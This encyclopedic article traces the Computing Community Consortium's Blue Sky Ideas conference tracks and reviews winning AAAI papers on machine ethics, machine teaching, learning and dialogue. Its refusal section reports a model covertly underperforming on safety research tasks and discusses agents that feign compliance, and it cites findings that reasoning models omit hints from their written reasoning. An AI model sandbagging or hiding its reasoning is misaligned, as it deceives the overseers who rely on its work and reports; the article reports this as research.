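# The Computing Community Consortium's Blue Sky Ideas Tracks and Awards at AI Conferences

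## How the tracks began and how they work

A Blue Sky Ideas track is a session at a computing conference for papers that propose new directions for research instead of reporting results. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US committee of computing researchers, sponsors these tracks and pays for up to three small prizes at each one. The first sessions took place in 2010 at conferences on programming languages and operating systems. Database researchers adopted the idea next, and artificial intelligence researchers had adopted it by 2013. The annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) was a major host from 2015.

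The Computing Research Association (CRA), the North American association of computing departments and laboratories, set up the CCC as a standing committee in 2006. The National Science Foundation, the US agency for basic research, pays for it under a cooperative agreement. In slides for a talk at the University of Hawaiʻi, the Computing Community Consortium (2019) described a council of 20 members from universities and companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, with staff supplied by the CRA. The council's job is to bring computing researchers together around long-range goals and present those goals to agencies that could fund them. The CCC calls this visioning, and most of it happens in workshops that produce reports and roadmaps. The conference tracks are the smaller of the two programmes on the Computing Community Consortium's *Visioning* page, where the CCC says it hopes to develop some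 of the conference ideas through the larger one.

### From "wacky ideas" to Blue Sky

The CCC sponsored its first session for what it then called "wacky ideas" at PLDI, a programming languages conference, in the summer of 2010, and another at OSDI, an operating systems conference, that autumn. The third, titled "Outrageous Ideas and Visions", took place in January 2011 at the Conference on Innovative Data Systems Research (CIDR), a database meeting. Hank Korth of Lehigh University wrote an account of it, which Gianchandani (2011) posted on the CCC's blog as *"Outrageous Ideas" at CIDR*. A subcommittee accepted 12 papers, and attendees ranked them to pick three winners. Jens Dittrich and Alekh Jindal of Saarland University came first with a design for one database system that could do the work of several specialised ones. Korth wrote that every paper had several strong supporters and several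 strong opponents, which he considered a success.

He held the sessions because he thought rigorous peer review works against unconventional work and ideas that are "innovative but not yet fully worked out". The CCC wanted to relax the reviewing but still have people write papers. Conferences already had informal late-night sessions for airing odd ideas, but a paper can reach people who were not in the room.

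Korth gave no evidence that reviewers mark such work down; he reported it as something researchers often lament. CIDR was also a poor place to test the claim because, as he acknowledged, it already welcomed risky approaches and provocative position papers. VLDB, the large international database conference, provides somewhat better evidence. Its 2011 meeting in Seattle had a "Challenges and Visions" track that drew 41 submissions, of which the committee chose 10 for presentation. *Standing-Room Only at a VLDB Challenges & Visions Session* (Gianchandani, 2011) reports that the audience overflowed into the corridor. At the end, all the presenters returned to the stage for 15 minutes, free to interrupt one another, and took questions such as which PhD dissertations might come out of their ideas. This shows demand for such a session, but not that VLDB's main track would have rejected those 41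 papers, because a short format and the chance of a prize could attract authors by themselves.

The first AI conference to host a track appears to have been AAMAS, the international conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems (software or robots that act on their own and interact with one another). *AAMAS, CCC Running Challenges and Visions Track* (Gianchandani, 2012) invited submissions in August 2012, and the session took place in St. Paul, Minnesota, in May 2013. An earlier AI conference may have hosted one, because *CCC to sponsor challenges and visions track at CIDR 2013* (Hines, 2012) reported that the CCC had sponsored eight sessions by December 2012 but named only CIDR 2011.

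The track got its present name in the winter of 2013–14, halfway through preparations for AAMAS 2014. The call for papers on the Logic List, a mailing list for logicians, set an October 2013 submission deadline and still used the title "Challenges and Visions". The conference timetable from IFAAMAS, the foundation behind AAMAS, lists a February 2014 deadline for final versions of "Blue Sky ideas" papers, and on 4 February Hines (2014) used the new name for the whole track in *Blue Sky Ideas Track Being Held at AAMAS 2014*. In October 2015, a workshop on biomedical data mining, one of the hosts that the Computing Community Consortium had announced that summer, still offered a "Challenges and Visions Track".

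### One track, step by step

A track starts with a request from conference organisers to the Computing Community Consortium (CCC). In both 2014 and 2022, the CCC asked only for a brief description of the conference and a proposed list of programme committee members. If the CCC agrees, it provides the prize money and the organisers write a call for papers.

The calls for papers are very similar. In 2011 VLDB said it would judge papers on "the extent to which they expand the possibilities and horizons of the field". In 2020 HCOMP, a conference on human computation (systems that hand parts of a task to people), used the same words and added that a paper might instead challenge the field's existing assumptions. Both limited papers to four pages. ICMI, a conference on multimodal interaction (systems that combine speech, gesture and other channels), asked for more in its 2023 call, which Hunter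 (2023) posted as *Announcing Call for Blue Sky Papers Track at ACM International Conference on Multimodal Interaction*. The organisers encouraged "high-risk controversial ideas" but expected authors to have reflected deeply and to argue rigorously.

The Computing Community Consortium's *Blue Sky Frequently Asked Questions* rule out both work that the authors are likely to submit to a conference within the next year and topics suitable for a current research proposal. Without these restrictions, a track could fill up with previews of nearly finished papers and disguised grant applications. Both restrictions look hard to enforce, because a committee cannot know what an author plans to submit next spring, and a researcher who has thought hard about a new problem will often be close to ready to apply for funding. The restrictions probably help mainly by telling honest authors what the organisers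 have in mind.

Reviewing and the choice of winners differ considerably from one conference to the next. AAMAS 2013 had perhaps the most careful procedure, which its chair described in full (Rosenschein (2013), in *CCC Sponsors Challenges and Visions Track at AAMAS 2013*). An eight-person committee, with Margo Seltzer representing the CCC, reviewed 24 submissions double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know one another's names, and cut them to six through ratings and discussion. Six members then ranked the remaining papers, still without knowing who had written them. The chair and a committee member who had written one of the papers did not vote. The committee chose three winners from the rankings by single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidates in turn and passes their votes to each voter's next choice. As a check, it also computed a Borda count, which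 gives a paper points for its place on each ballot, and got the same three papers in the same order.

The process could be much lighter, as it was at ACM Hypertext, a conference on linked documents and social media. Its 2018 track received five submissions and accepted three, and all three won prizes, ranked by their review scores. Mark Bernstein was an author of two of them, according to ACM Hypertext's *Winners of Blue sky Best paper* page. Selectivity varied widely between tracks. At VLDB in 2011, three of 41 papers won prizes. The CCC's 2019 slides give an average of 13 submissions per track, over 17 tracks at ten conferences in four years. With three prizes for 13 papers, nearly one in four would win.

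The standard prizes are travel grants of up to $1,000, $750 and $500, which reimburse winners for airfare, lodging, meals and conference registration. Because the CCC follows standard US federal travel policy, winners must fly economy class on US carriers, pay for their own alcohol and provide a receipt for any expense of $75 or more. Organisers have some freedom in dividing the money. In 2021, AAMAS's *Blue Sky Ideas Track* offered $1,000 for the best paper and $500 for each of two special mentions.

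VLDB advertised the standard prize amounts in its call for 2011, and ICMI offered the same amounts in its May 2023 call. US consumer prices rose by about a third in between, so the prizes lost roughly a quarter of their purchasing power. The amounts may have changed since 2023, but the CCC still mentioned travel grants for several winners in its February 2026 announcement for SEMANTiCS, a conference on semantic technology.

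The programme costs the CCC very little. A full set of prizes is $2,250, so the 17 tracks in the 2019 slides would have cost $38,250 over four years if all had paid out in full. An award of $500 towards a flight probably persuades few people to write a paper they would not otherwise have written. The money more likely matters to the organisers, who get a sponsor's name and a reason to set aside a session, and to the winners afterwards, who can list the award on their CVs. Winners also get some publicity. Wright (2017), in *Blue Sky Ideas Conference Track*, mentioned an invitation to write up the idea for the CCC's Great Innovative Idea series.

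### AAAI and the seniority rule

AAAI added Blue Sky talks at AAAI-15, its January 2015 conference in Austin, Texas. *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Morris, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) listed them among that year's innovations. Sven Koenig, who co-chaired the AAAI-15 programme, had sat on the committee for the AAMAS track two years earlier, which may be how AAAI got the idea.

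AAAI made room for the talks by splitting its existing Senior Member Presentation Track, in which established researchers gave broad talks, into two parts. Summary Talks covered a well-developed body of research or an important new area, and Blue Sky Ideas covered visions of what the field might do next. Together they received 30 submissions. Other senior researchers reviewed them and accepted 20, of which 13 were Blue Sky talks. Before the conference, a separate committee picked the best three Blue Sky papers, whose authors could speak in a plenary session. Morris and colleagues reported rooms so full that people stood or sat on the floor.

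Two-thirds of the submissions got in, compared with 27 per cent (539 of 1,991) in the conference's main programme. AAAI had already done much of the selection by restricting who could apply. For AAAI-20, held in New York in 2020, the Computing Community Consortium said applicants needed at least five years since the PhD, international recognition, and a significant record of AI publications. Younger colleagues could be co-authors, but the senior member had to be first author and give the talk. By AAAI-23, AAAI had loosened the wording to "a significant number of years" since the PhD and promised to consider exceptions case by case. It had also added a third kind of talk, on building bridges between research communities. Despite the track's name, applicants did not need the official rank of AAAI Senior Member in either year.

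An applicant to AAAI-23 sent a one-page outline of the talk, a CV of up to two pages and a signed paper of two to six pages, not counting references. The CV had to show that the speaker was qualified, which for a Blue Sky talk meant having contributed to related topics. Members of the AAAI programme committee reviewed the paper under guidelines written for the track, and the track's two co-chairs made the final decision.

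This is an odd way to look for unconventional ideas. Korth complained that reviewers favour the familiar, and showing them the author's name and CV lets them favour familiar people as well as familiar ideas. People new to a field, who are the least attached to its assumptions, cannot apply unless the chairs make an exception. A student with a good idea would have had to give first authorship to a supervisor.

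There is a reasonable case for favoring established researchers. A vision paper has no experiment or proof to check, so a reviewer has to guess whether the proposed direction will be productive, and the author's record is some evidence about that. Someone with twenty years in a field also knows which "new" ideas people have already tried. AAAI wanted Blue Sky speakers to show this kind of knowledge and told them to relate their talks to the existing literature as far as possible. Established researchers also risk less by being wrong in public, and they often have the students and grants to pursue a direction they propose, which matters to a sponsor that wants to shape research agendas. The data-mining conference SDM similarly described its 2024 Blue Sky track as a way to invite leaders of the community to write position papers.

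The practice at AAMAS counts against the seniority rule. Its *Blue Sky Ideas* call for AAMAS 2026 provides for double-blind review, as in 2013, and for four-page papers. AAMAS has evidently been content to keep judging visions without knowing whose they are, which suggests that AAAI did not need signed papers to run a workable track. The rule makes more sense as a carryover from the programme into which AAAI fitted the talks. It suits a conference that wants its established members to say where the field should go, but it does much less for unknown authors whom ordinary review might have passed over.

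### Where the tracks stand in 2026

The CCC's sponsorship at AAAI seems to have lapsed, although the talks continue. The CCC announced the AAAI-22 winners in March 2022, in a post in its *Archive for the 'Blue Sky' category*. In the call for AAAI-23, AAAI named the CCC as a sponsor and gave the three prize sums. The AAAI-24 proceedings have a section of Blue Sky papers, which appears in dblp's *38th AAAI 2024* listing, but that does not establish who, if anyone, paid for prizes. In its call for the 2025 *Senior Member Presentation Track*, AAAI said the track would run as it had in 2024 and listed the features that would carry over. The list included the published papers and the three kinds of talk, but not the awards, which had been on the equivalent list two years earlier. The call also no longer named the CCC.

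AAAI (2025) issued much the same call for AAAI-26, again without mentioning prizes or the CCC. The call might have omitted a sponsor that was still paying, but the CCC's announcements also suggest that the prizes had stopped. Its Blue Sky posts from December 2025 to September 2026 include winners from three other conferences but none from AAAI-26, which met in Singapore in January. AAAI-26 still included Blue Sky talks, and AAAI (2026) listed them among the year's special tracks at the opening ceremony. AAAI has appointed chairs for the Senior Member track at AAAI-27, in Montréal in February 2027, but it is not known whether the CCC will be involved. If the prizes did stop, AAAI has continued the Blue Sky talks without them for at least two conferences, which suggests that the money mattered mainly at the start.

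The CCC has continued to add tracks at other conferences, increasingly in data mining and related fields. The Foundations of Software Engineering symposium had a track in 2014, as did a 2015 robotics workshop in Rome for the fiftieth anniversary of Shakey, the first mobile robot able to reason about its own actions. The Computing Community Consortium's *Posts Tagged 'Blue Sky Ideas'* includes both. SIGSPATIAL, a conference on geographic information systems, held tracks in 2015, 2018 and 2022, and ICMI began hosting them in 2021. In 2025 the CCC sponsored tracks at the data-mining conferences SDM and ICDM and at the Health Day of KDD, another data-mining conference, according to its posts on awards. Hypertext also had a track again that year.

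For 2026, the CCC sponsored AAMAS (Paphos, Cyprus, May) and announced tracks at SEMANTiCS (Ghent, September), ICMI (Naples, October) and ICDM (Shenyang, China, November). It published the AAMAS winners in June and the SEMANTiCS winners on 24 September. AAMAS has already issued its *Call for Blue Sky Ideas* for 2027. Its organisers still want the track for the reason Korth gave in 2011, to provide a place for risky ideas outside the "result-oriented standards" that reviewers apply in the main programme.

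## The AAAI winners, and their papers on ethics and norms

At least 20 papers won Blue Sky prizes at AAAI conferences between 2015 and 2022, and seven of them are about ethics or social norms. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) was the first of the seven. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) won the next year, as did a paper on disobedient machines. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) is the latest. The other six won between 2016 and 2019, when they made up more than half of the known winners.

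| Year | Winning papers, with places where the CCC gave them |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Zhu, *Machine Teaching*; Milano and Van Hentenryck, *Emerging Architectures for Global System Science*; Kraus, *Intelligent Agents for Rehabilitation and Care* |
| 2016 | Ackley, *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation*; Greene and colleagues, *Embedding Ethical Principles*; Perlis, *Five Dimensions of Reasoning in the Wild* |
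| 2017 | Aha and Coman, *The AI Rebellion*; Conitzer and colleagues, *Moral Decision Making Frameworks* |
| 2018 | 1st: Paiva, Santos and Santos, *Engineering Pro-Sociality*; 2nd: Laird and Mohan, *Learning Fast and Slow*; 3rd: Mahadevan, *Imagination Machines* |
| 2019 | 1st: Langley, *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*; 2nd: Rossi and Mattei, *Building Ethically Bounded AI*; 3rd: Smyth, *Recommender Systems* |
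| 2020 | 1st: Cohen, *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research*; 2nd: Kraus and colleagues, *AI for Explaining Decisions*; 3rd: Ocampo Diaz and Ng, *Unveiling Hidden Intentions* |
| 2021 | No winners on record |
| 2022 | 1st: Das, *Local Justice*; 2nd: Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, *Training on the Test Set*; 3rd: Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks, *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* |
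| 2023–2026 | No winners on record |

The winners' names come from the CCC's blog. *Blue Sky Ideas Track Held at AAAI-15* (Wright, 2015) and *Blue Sky Ideas Track Held at AAAI-16* (Wright, 2016) each list three winners without ranking them. The Computing Community Consortium's 2017 post lists two papers, and the row for that year may lack a third. *Blue Sky Ideas Conference Track at AAAI-18* (Wright, 2018), *Blue Sky Ideas Conference Track at AAAI-19* (Wright, 2019), and the Computing Community Consortium's announcements for 2020 and 2022 give the winners' places.

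It is hard to explain why the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) apparently announced no winners at AAAI in 2021, when it announced winners at AAMAS and ICMI. Any AAAI winners that year would have come from the five Blue Sky papers listed in the proceedings (AAAI, 2021). In 2023 the call promised three awards and AAAI (2023) published four Blue Sky papers, so three of the four would have won if the CCC gave the awards as planned. No announcement of winners has turned up for that conference or any AAAI conference since.

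The AAAI page of conference paper awards lists outstanding papers, student papers, demonstrations and posters, but it omits the Blue Sky prizes even for years in which the CCC named the winners. The prizes' absence from that page, or from the AAAI announcement of the 2021 awards, is therefore not evidence that the CCC withheld them.

### Ethical limits on preferences

Software can combine several people's wishes with a voting rule. Each person ranks the options, and the rule picks the one that best satisfies the rankings. Greene and colleagues pointed out that such a rule may choose something unethical or unsafe. They were considering groups of people and machines that make decisions together, for instance about a patient's treatment.

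One possible fix, which Greene and colleagues raised as an open question, is to treat ethical principles as the preferences of an extra, imaginary participant. But the real participants could outvote the imaginary one, as when four doctors prefer a plan that ignores a patient's refusal of treatment and only the imaginary participant votes to respect it.

Greene and colleagues proposed constraints instead. A hard constraint removes every option that violates it, while a soft constraint allows degrees of satisfaction, and the system can override it when a bad individual action leads to a better overall result. AI researchers already had a notation, called CP-nets, for preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring to drive slowly on a country road. Where outcomes are uncertain, a "chance constraint" caps the probability of breaking a rule. They also wanted to replace the voting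 rule with "fusion", an operation that combines preferences while keeping them consistent with the participants' values and preventing them from overriding ethical principles.

Much of the paper is about why this is difficult. A rule such as "don't lie" does not specify any machine movements, so the machine has to recognise which statements would be lies. Weighing consequences requires it to represent the available actions, and acting from good character requires it to recognise the kind of situation it is in. Greene and colleagues thought all three approaches, fully implemented, would need something like general intelligence. Even a good set of rules sometimes produces an unacceptable result or does not cover the case. They borrowed Aristotle's idea that a judge needs "equity", the ability to correct or supplement the law in such cases.

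They borrowed one possible approach from brain research. Most people hesitate to push someone off a footbridge to save five others. According to Greene and colleagues, one brain system supports the rule against killing, another supports the calculation of lives saved, and a third determines how much weight each gets. A machine could start with simple rules and gradually learn when its own cost-benefit calculations are reliable.

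The weakest step is fusion, because the paper describes what the operation should achieve but gives no procedure for it. If every option violates some hard constraint, none can be chosen, and the paper assigns such conflicts to a "conflict resolution engine" that it does not design. The brain research doesn't solve this problem, since it describes how people reach moral decisions without establishing whether those decisions are good. Greene and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet have a solution.

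The early follow-up was mostly talks, teaching and short papers. In slides from January, Rossi (2017) listed two further papers of her own, a commentary by Greene in *Science* on driverless cars, and courses at Tulane and Harvard. Three other researchers, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, developed the constraint idea more fully in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, which won a distinguished paper award at AAAI-21. Their planner completes its task as well as it can while obeying a separately specified ethical theory, and they tested it in simulated driving. It works for a single agent, so it does not address the group problem that Greene and colleagues left unsolved.

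Rossi returned to the subject with Nicholas Mattei, then a colleague at IBM, in *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2019). An agent that must handle unexpected situations needs some freedom in how it pursues a goal, and Rossi and Mattei wanted ethical principles to limit that freedom. Earlier systems tended to use written rules for both goals and ethics, or to learn both from examples. The paper proposed a modular design in which engineers could choose any technique for either part, and the context would determine how much weight each part received.

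For example, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019), a group that included Rossi and Mattei, trained one policy to score points in the video game Pac-Man and another to imitate players who avoided eating ghosts. A third component chose which policy to follow at each step. An observer can see which policy is in control at any moment, but the third component can still choose the one that eats ghosts. A weighted ethical consideration is a strong preference that a large enough reward can outweigh, so this design is less strict than "bounded" implies.

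Rossi and Mattei also hoped to derive the ethical properties of a whole system from those of its parts. This seems to me the weakest part of the proposal.

Two automated dispensers could each stay within the safe dose of a drug and together give a patient too much. Safe components make a safe system only if someone has specified how they interact, which is the difficult part.

The modular design has lasted better than the focus on ethics. Rossi and Mattei co-wrote *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, one of the five Blue Sky papers at AAAI-21, and a magazine article on the same theme, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025). In this later work, the controlling component mainly decides when a quick answer from experience is enough and when the system should reason more slowly.

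### Moral judgments from games and examples

Conitzer and colleagues wanted a general method for moral decisions rather than special rules for every application. AI systems usually choose the action with the best expected consequences. But most people think it is wrong to take a healthy patient's organs, even to save five others. People also consider the past, such as who made a promise or did someone a favour.

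Their main example is the trust game. Player 1 receives $100 and may hand back any part of it. The experimenter triples that part and gives it to player 2, who may return some of the money to player 1. If both care only about their own money, player 2 returns nothing. Player 1 expects this and keeps the full $100, so player 2 gets nothing. But real people generally give money in both roles.

Conitzer had already worked with Letchford and Jain on a method that comes closer to what people do. It solves the game, changes the players' preferences in light of the solution, and solves it again. After the first round, player 2 wants player 1 to end up with at least the $100 she could have had by giving nothing, as long as he does no worse than before. Suppose she can give only multiples of $50 and he can return only multiples of $100. If she gives $50, he receives $150 and returns $100, which leaves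 her with $150 and him with $50. She chooses this over giving the full $100, because he would then return only the $100 he had to, leaving her with $100.

That result sets new minimums of $150 for her and $50 for him. Now she can safely give everything. He receives $300 and returns $200, so she finishes with $200 and he finishes with $100. Another round changes nothing. What player 2 owes player 1 depends on what she risked by trusting him, so simply making him generous would miss the point of the example.

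The method covers only two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened. Conitzer and colleagues also noted that a standard game description can leave out morally important facts. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless someone diverts it, in which case it will kill another. The two choices look identical in the game, although many people think diverting the train is worse. The researchers suggested labelling one action at each decision as "passive", so that the method could distinguish doing harm from allowing it.

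Their other approach was machine learning. Researchers would describe many dilemmas by their morally relevant features, ask people which actions were wrong, and train a system to predict the answers. For kidney allocation, the features might include how urgently a patient needs a transplant and how likely the body is to reject it. Researchers could also combine the two approaches by using the result of the game analysis as one of the features.

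Conitzer and colleagues argued that a system trained on human judgments could be morally better than people, because combining many people's views could cancel out individual mistakes. This works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but not for ones that people share. For example, they noted that the wording of a dilemma can shift people's answers in a consistent direction. Averaging more answers to the same wording would preserve that error.

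Three of the authors soon tried the approach on kidney exchange. With Freedman and Dickerson, they received an honourable mention at AAAI-18 for *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary patients and used the answers to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. This was a cautious use of public opinion, since it never reduced the number of transplants.

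In 2017, Conitzer and colleagues ruled out describing dilemmas in ordinary language because AI could not handle it well enough. Language models have removed that obstacle. In *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement through the Delphi Experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1.7 million human judgments about everyday situations described in plain sentences. It handled many new situations well but also reproduced social biases, as one would expect if averaging doesn't remove errors that people share. It is also still unclear whose judgments to use. AAAI gave the best paper award in its 2026 AI alignment track to a study of how well language models match opinion around the world.

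Conitzer and colleagues acknowledged support for their paper from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, under a project called "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence". The CCC's guidance excludes topics suitable for a current research proposal, but the winning idea already had a grant.

### Refusing and justifying

In *The AI Rebellion* (2017), David Aha and Alexandra Coman, both of the Naval Research Laboratory, argued for "rebel agents", which can reject a goal or plan or object to what others are doing. A machine that always obeys will carry out even mistaken or harmful instructions, although science fiction has made machine disobedience look like a threat. Their framework for designing such agents covers the lead-up to a refusal, the decision to refuse, the refusal itself and its aftermath. With two colleagues, they presented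 a related framework at the *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* the same week.

The framework helps designers describe a refusal, but it does not tell an agent when refusing is right. Deciding this is the hard part, because an agent with poor judgment could use the same ability to reject a legitimate order. A military drone that refuses to fire on civilians is reassuring only if it can reliably identify civilians. Openness also matters, because people can overrule or reassign an agent that says no but may not notice one that pretends to comply. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI judged that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

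Some systems can explain their decisions and others can follow social norms. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (2019), Pat Langley called for agents that do both and can defend their actions to people afterwards by appeal to the norms, which he called justified agency. For example, a driver who runs a red light with a badly injured passenger can admit breaking one norm and cite a more important one. To do the same, a machine would need to know both norms and which matters more, and to remember the alternatives it had considered.

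Langley hypothesized that an agent with the first two abilities would have most of what it needs for the third. He proposed testbeds and experiments to check this, which makes his paper easier to test than most of the others. The hypothesis is plausible for a planning program that stores its options and the reasons for rejecting them. It is much less plausible for a neural network, which can produce a good justification that had little to do with its decision.

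Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of this problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A justification from such a model may cite the right norms and still be a poor guide to what the model will do next.

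### Cooperation and scarce resources

The other two papers are about the effects of AI on groups and institutions. In *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents* (2018), Ana Paiva, Fernando P. Santos and Francisco C. Santos asked how machines could encourage people to make sacrifices to help one another. They proposed using game theory and simulations to study mixed populations of people and machines, and then running experiments in which people interact with software agents or robots.

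Simulated players may learn to copy a helpful machine, but real people may take advantage of it. In *Algorithm Exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that people expected AI players to be about as cooperative as humans but cooperated with them less. Later work has also paid more attention to cooperation among machines. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, one of the four Blue Sky papers at AAAI-23, Conitzer and Oesterheld proposed a research agenda on the game theory of advanced AI agents. In his talk *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2024) used the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden stock market collapse, as an example of algorithms interacting badly. He and Oesterheld shared a best poster award at AAAI-25 for work with three colleagues on games in which some players are in equivalent positions.

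Das considered how algorithms should help allocate housing for homeless people, organs for transplantation and donated food. Designers often start by choosing a mathematical objective that balances fairness against efficiency. Das argued that they should first learn from political philosophers' work on "local justice", the study of how particular institutions distribute scarce goods. Hospitals and housing agencies have long experience with waiting lists and with giving priority to the neediest or to those likely to benefit most.

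These principles conflict, and a record of what institutions have done cannot settle which one they should follow. The family in the worst situation may not be the family that an apartment would help most. Still, the record can show what institutions would lose by adopting a formula. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2024) studied how caseworkers had assigned help to homeless households before a formula governed the choice. Simple rules predicted many of the decisions. When caseworkers departed from those rules to give a household more intensive help, the household benefited more than one chosen at random would have.

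## Winning papers on learning, evaluation and human interaction

Machine learning usually starts with data and ends with a model. In *Machine Teaching*, one of the winning papers at AAAI-15, Xiaojin Zhu (2015) of the University of Wisconsin–Madison considered the reverse problem, in which a teacher already has the right model and looks for training examples that would lead a learner to it. A later survey, *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018), gives the example of a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock. She can't copy that ability into a student's head, so she has to choose good specimens. An attacker who feeds misleading emails to a spam filter is also a teacher in this sense.

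### The smallest training set

Zhu stated the teacher's task as an optimisation problem:

minimise R(θ̂) + λE(D), where θ̂ = A(D)

Here D is the training set the teacher chooses, A is the learner's algorithm, and θ̂ is the model that A produces from D. R measures how far θ̂ is from the teacher's target model, θ\*, for instance by the squared distance between their parameters. E is the effort of teaching with D, which can be the number of examples, and λ is the weight on that effort. If the learner must reach θ\* exactly and all examples take the same effort, the solution is the smallest training set that produces θ\*. Finding it is hard in general, because the teacher has to work out which model A would produce from each possible training set.

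Suppose the learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, to a precision of 0.01. Numbers below the threshold are negative and the rest are positive. If the learner sees random numbers with correct labels, it can narrow the threshold only to the gap between the highest negative number and the lowest positive one. A hundred random numbers are about 0.01 apart on average, so it needs on the order of 100 examples. A learner that can choose which numbers to have labelled can start at 0.5 and halve the remaining interval with every answer. It needs seven answers, which narrow the interval to 1/128. A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.3 needs to give only two examples, 0.295 as a negative and 0.305 as a positive. For a precision of 0.001, Zhu and colleagues put the three figures at about 1,000, 10 and 2.

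This works only if the teacher knows the threshold and knows that the learner is looking for a single threshold and will always pick one that fits its examples. She also needs error-free labels and the freedom to use any number as an example. Zhu's *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, a 2013 forerunner of the prize paper, called the teacher's knowledge of the learner "a strong assumption" and suggested that later work could have the teacher test the learner instead. The comparison also leaves out the work of discovering the threshold in the first place, which probably took far more than two examples and which machine teaching does not make easier.

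Zhu and colleagues used line fitting to show that a teacher's small mistakes about the learner can ruin the lesson. Suppose the target is a line through the origin with a slope of 2. Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, recovers it from the single point x = 1, y = 2. Ridge regression, which penalises steep slopes, produces a slope of 1 from that point if the penalty weight is 1, so the teacher has to change y to 4 to get a slope of 2. If the learner's penalty weight is actually 3, the changed point produces a slope of 1.

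People are harder to model than line-fitting programs. In his AAAI talk, Zhu described an experiment in which people learned to sort items on either side of a threshold. Those who studied examples chosen using a model of human memory got 72.5 per cent of test items right, against 69.8 per cent for those who studied random examples. The difference was statistically significant but tiny compared with a reduction from 100 examples to 2.

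Machine teaching has developed more steadily as a mathematical subject. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, worked out the size of the smallest training sets for ridge regression and two other common methods. *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) listed applications in pedagogy, trustworthy AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The prize did little to start this research, because Zhu used his Blue Sky talk to promote an existing programme. He had published the basic optimisation problem two years before the talk, and Goldman and Kearns had studied minimum teaching sets in the 1990s.

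### Learning on purpose

In Zhu's setting, someone else picks the learner's examples. Laird and Mohan (2018), in *Learning Fast and Slow*, wanted machines that could also arrange their own. They distinguished automatic learning, which is built in and can't be started or stopped at will, from deliberate learning, such as repeating a phone number aloud or making index cards before an exam. Their main claim was that deliberate learning has no separate way of storing knowledge. It only creates experiences from which automatic learning extracts knowledge.

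If that is right, engineers could build general agents without inventing a new mechanism for each kind of learning. AI researchers had tended to invent separate ones for learning from analogy, instruction and demonstration. Laird and Mohan suggested that one core set of automatic mechanisms could serve all of these. They claimed only that this might be sufficient, and left open whether it was necessary.

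Laird and Mohan's example was Rosie, a robotic agent that learns new tasks by talking to a human instructor. It had learned more than thirty puzzles and games, and some navigation and delivery tasks. When Rosie does not know the goal of a game, it asks. Once it knows the goal, it searches for a solution and asks for advice if the search fails. After succeeding with help, it replays the episode from memory and analyses why those steps worked. They reported that Rosie learned later tasks much faster when these overlapped with earlier ones.

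Rosie is better evidence for shared mechanisms than for deliberation. It always asks the instructor about a missing definition and always reviews an episode straight after finishing it, so it never chooses between ways of learning or forgoes learning because it is occupied with other work. Laird and Mohan acknowledged this. They also acknowledged that Soar, the software Rosie runs on, allowed agents to write some knowledge directly into long-term memory, contrary to their theory, and called this a temporary anomaly.

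Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 can do much of the deliberate kind of learning. They can detect when they lack information, look it up, run experiments and leave notes for later. They usually lack the automatic kind because a model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Practice therefore doesn't improve the model, and an agent's notes help only when it rereads them. Laird and Mohan thought animals were nearly the opposite, learning automatically but without strategies for learning. In 2024 they returned to the thesis in a "redux" of *Learning Fast and Slow*, which stressed that agents need to learn continuously.

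The 2018 paper also described attempts to improve the automatic mechanisms themselves. People do this with sleep, exercise and stimulant drugs, but the paper's only machine example was a character in the television series *Westworld*. Language models now help write the software that trains their successors. This is closer to the idea than anything available in 2018, although it changes how a later model learns rather than how the agent itself does.

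Sridhar Mahadevan, another 2018 winner, called for "imagination machines" that could go beyond the patterns in their data and consider what might exist or happen instead. David Ackley's *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation* (2016) was about hardware as much as AI. He wanted computers that could grow without limit as people added parts, with software that could survive faults much as living things do.

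### Conversations with a plan behind them

*Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (Cohen, 2020) recommended a forty-year-old approach. Cohen wanted neural networks to translate a person's words into a logical form, and a separate program to reason about the plan behind them. An earlier position paper of the same name (Cohen, 2018) contains the detailed argument.

Booking systems at the time worked by filling in a form. If a system asked when a customer wanted to eat, it could handle "7pm" but typically not "the earliest time available". A customer who replied with another question broke the expected sequence. Chatbots trained on human conversations were more flexible, but Cohen thought they only imitated dialogue, because they had no intentions. They did not try again after failing, as someone who intends to achieve something would.

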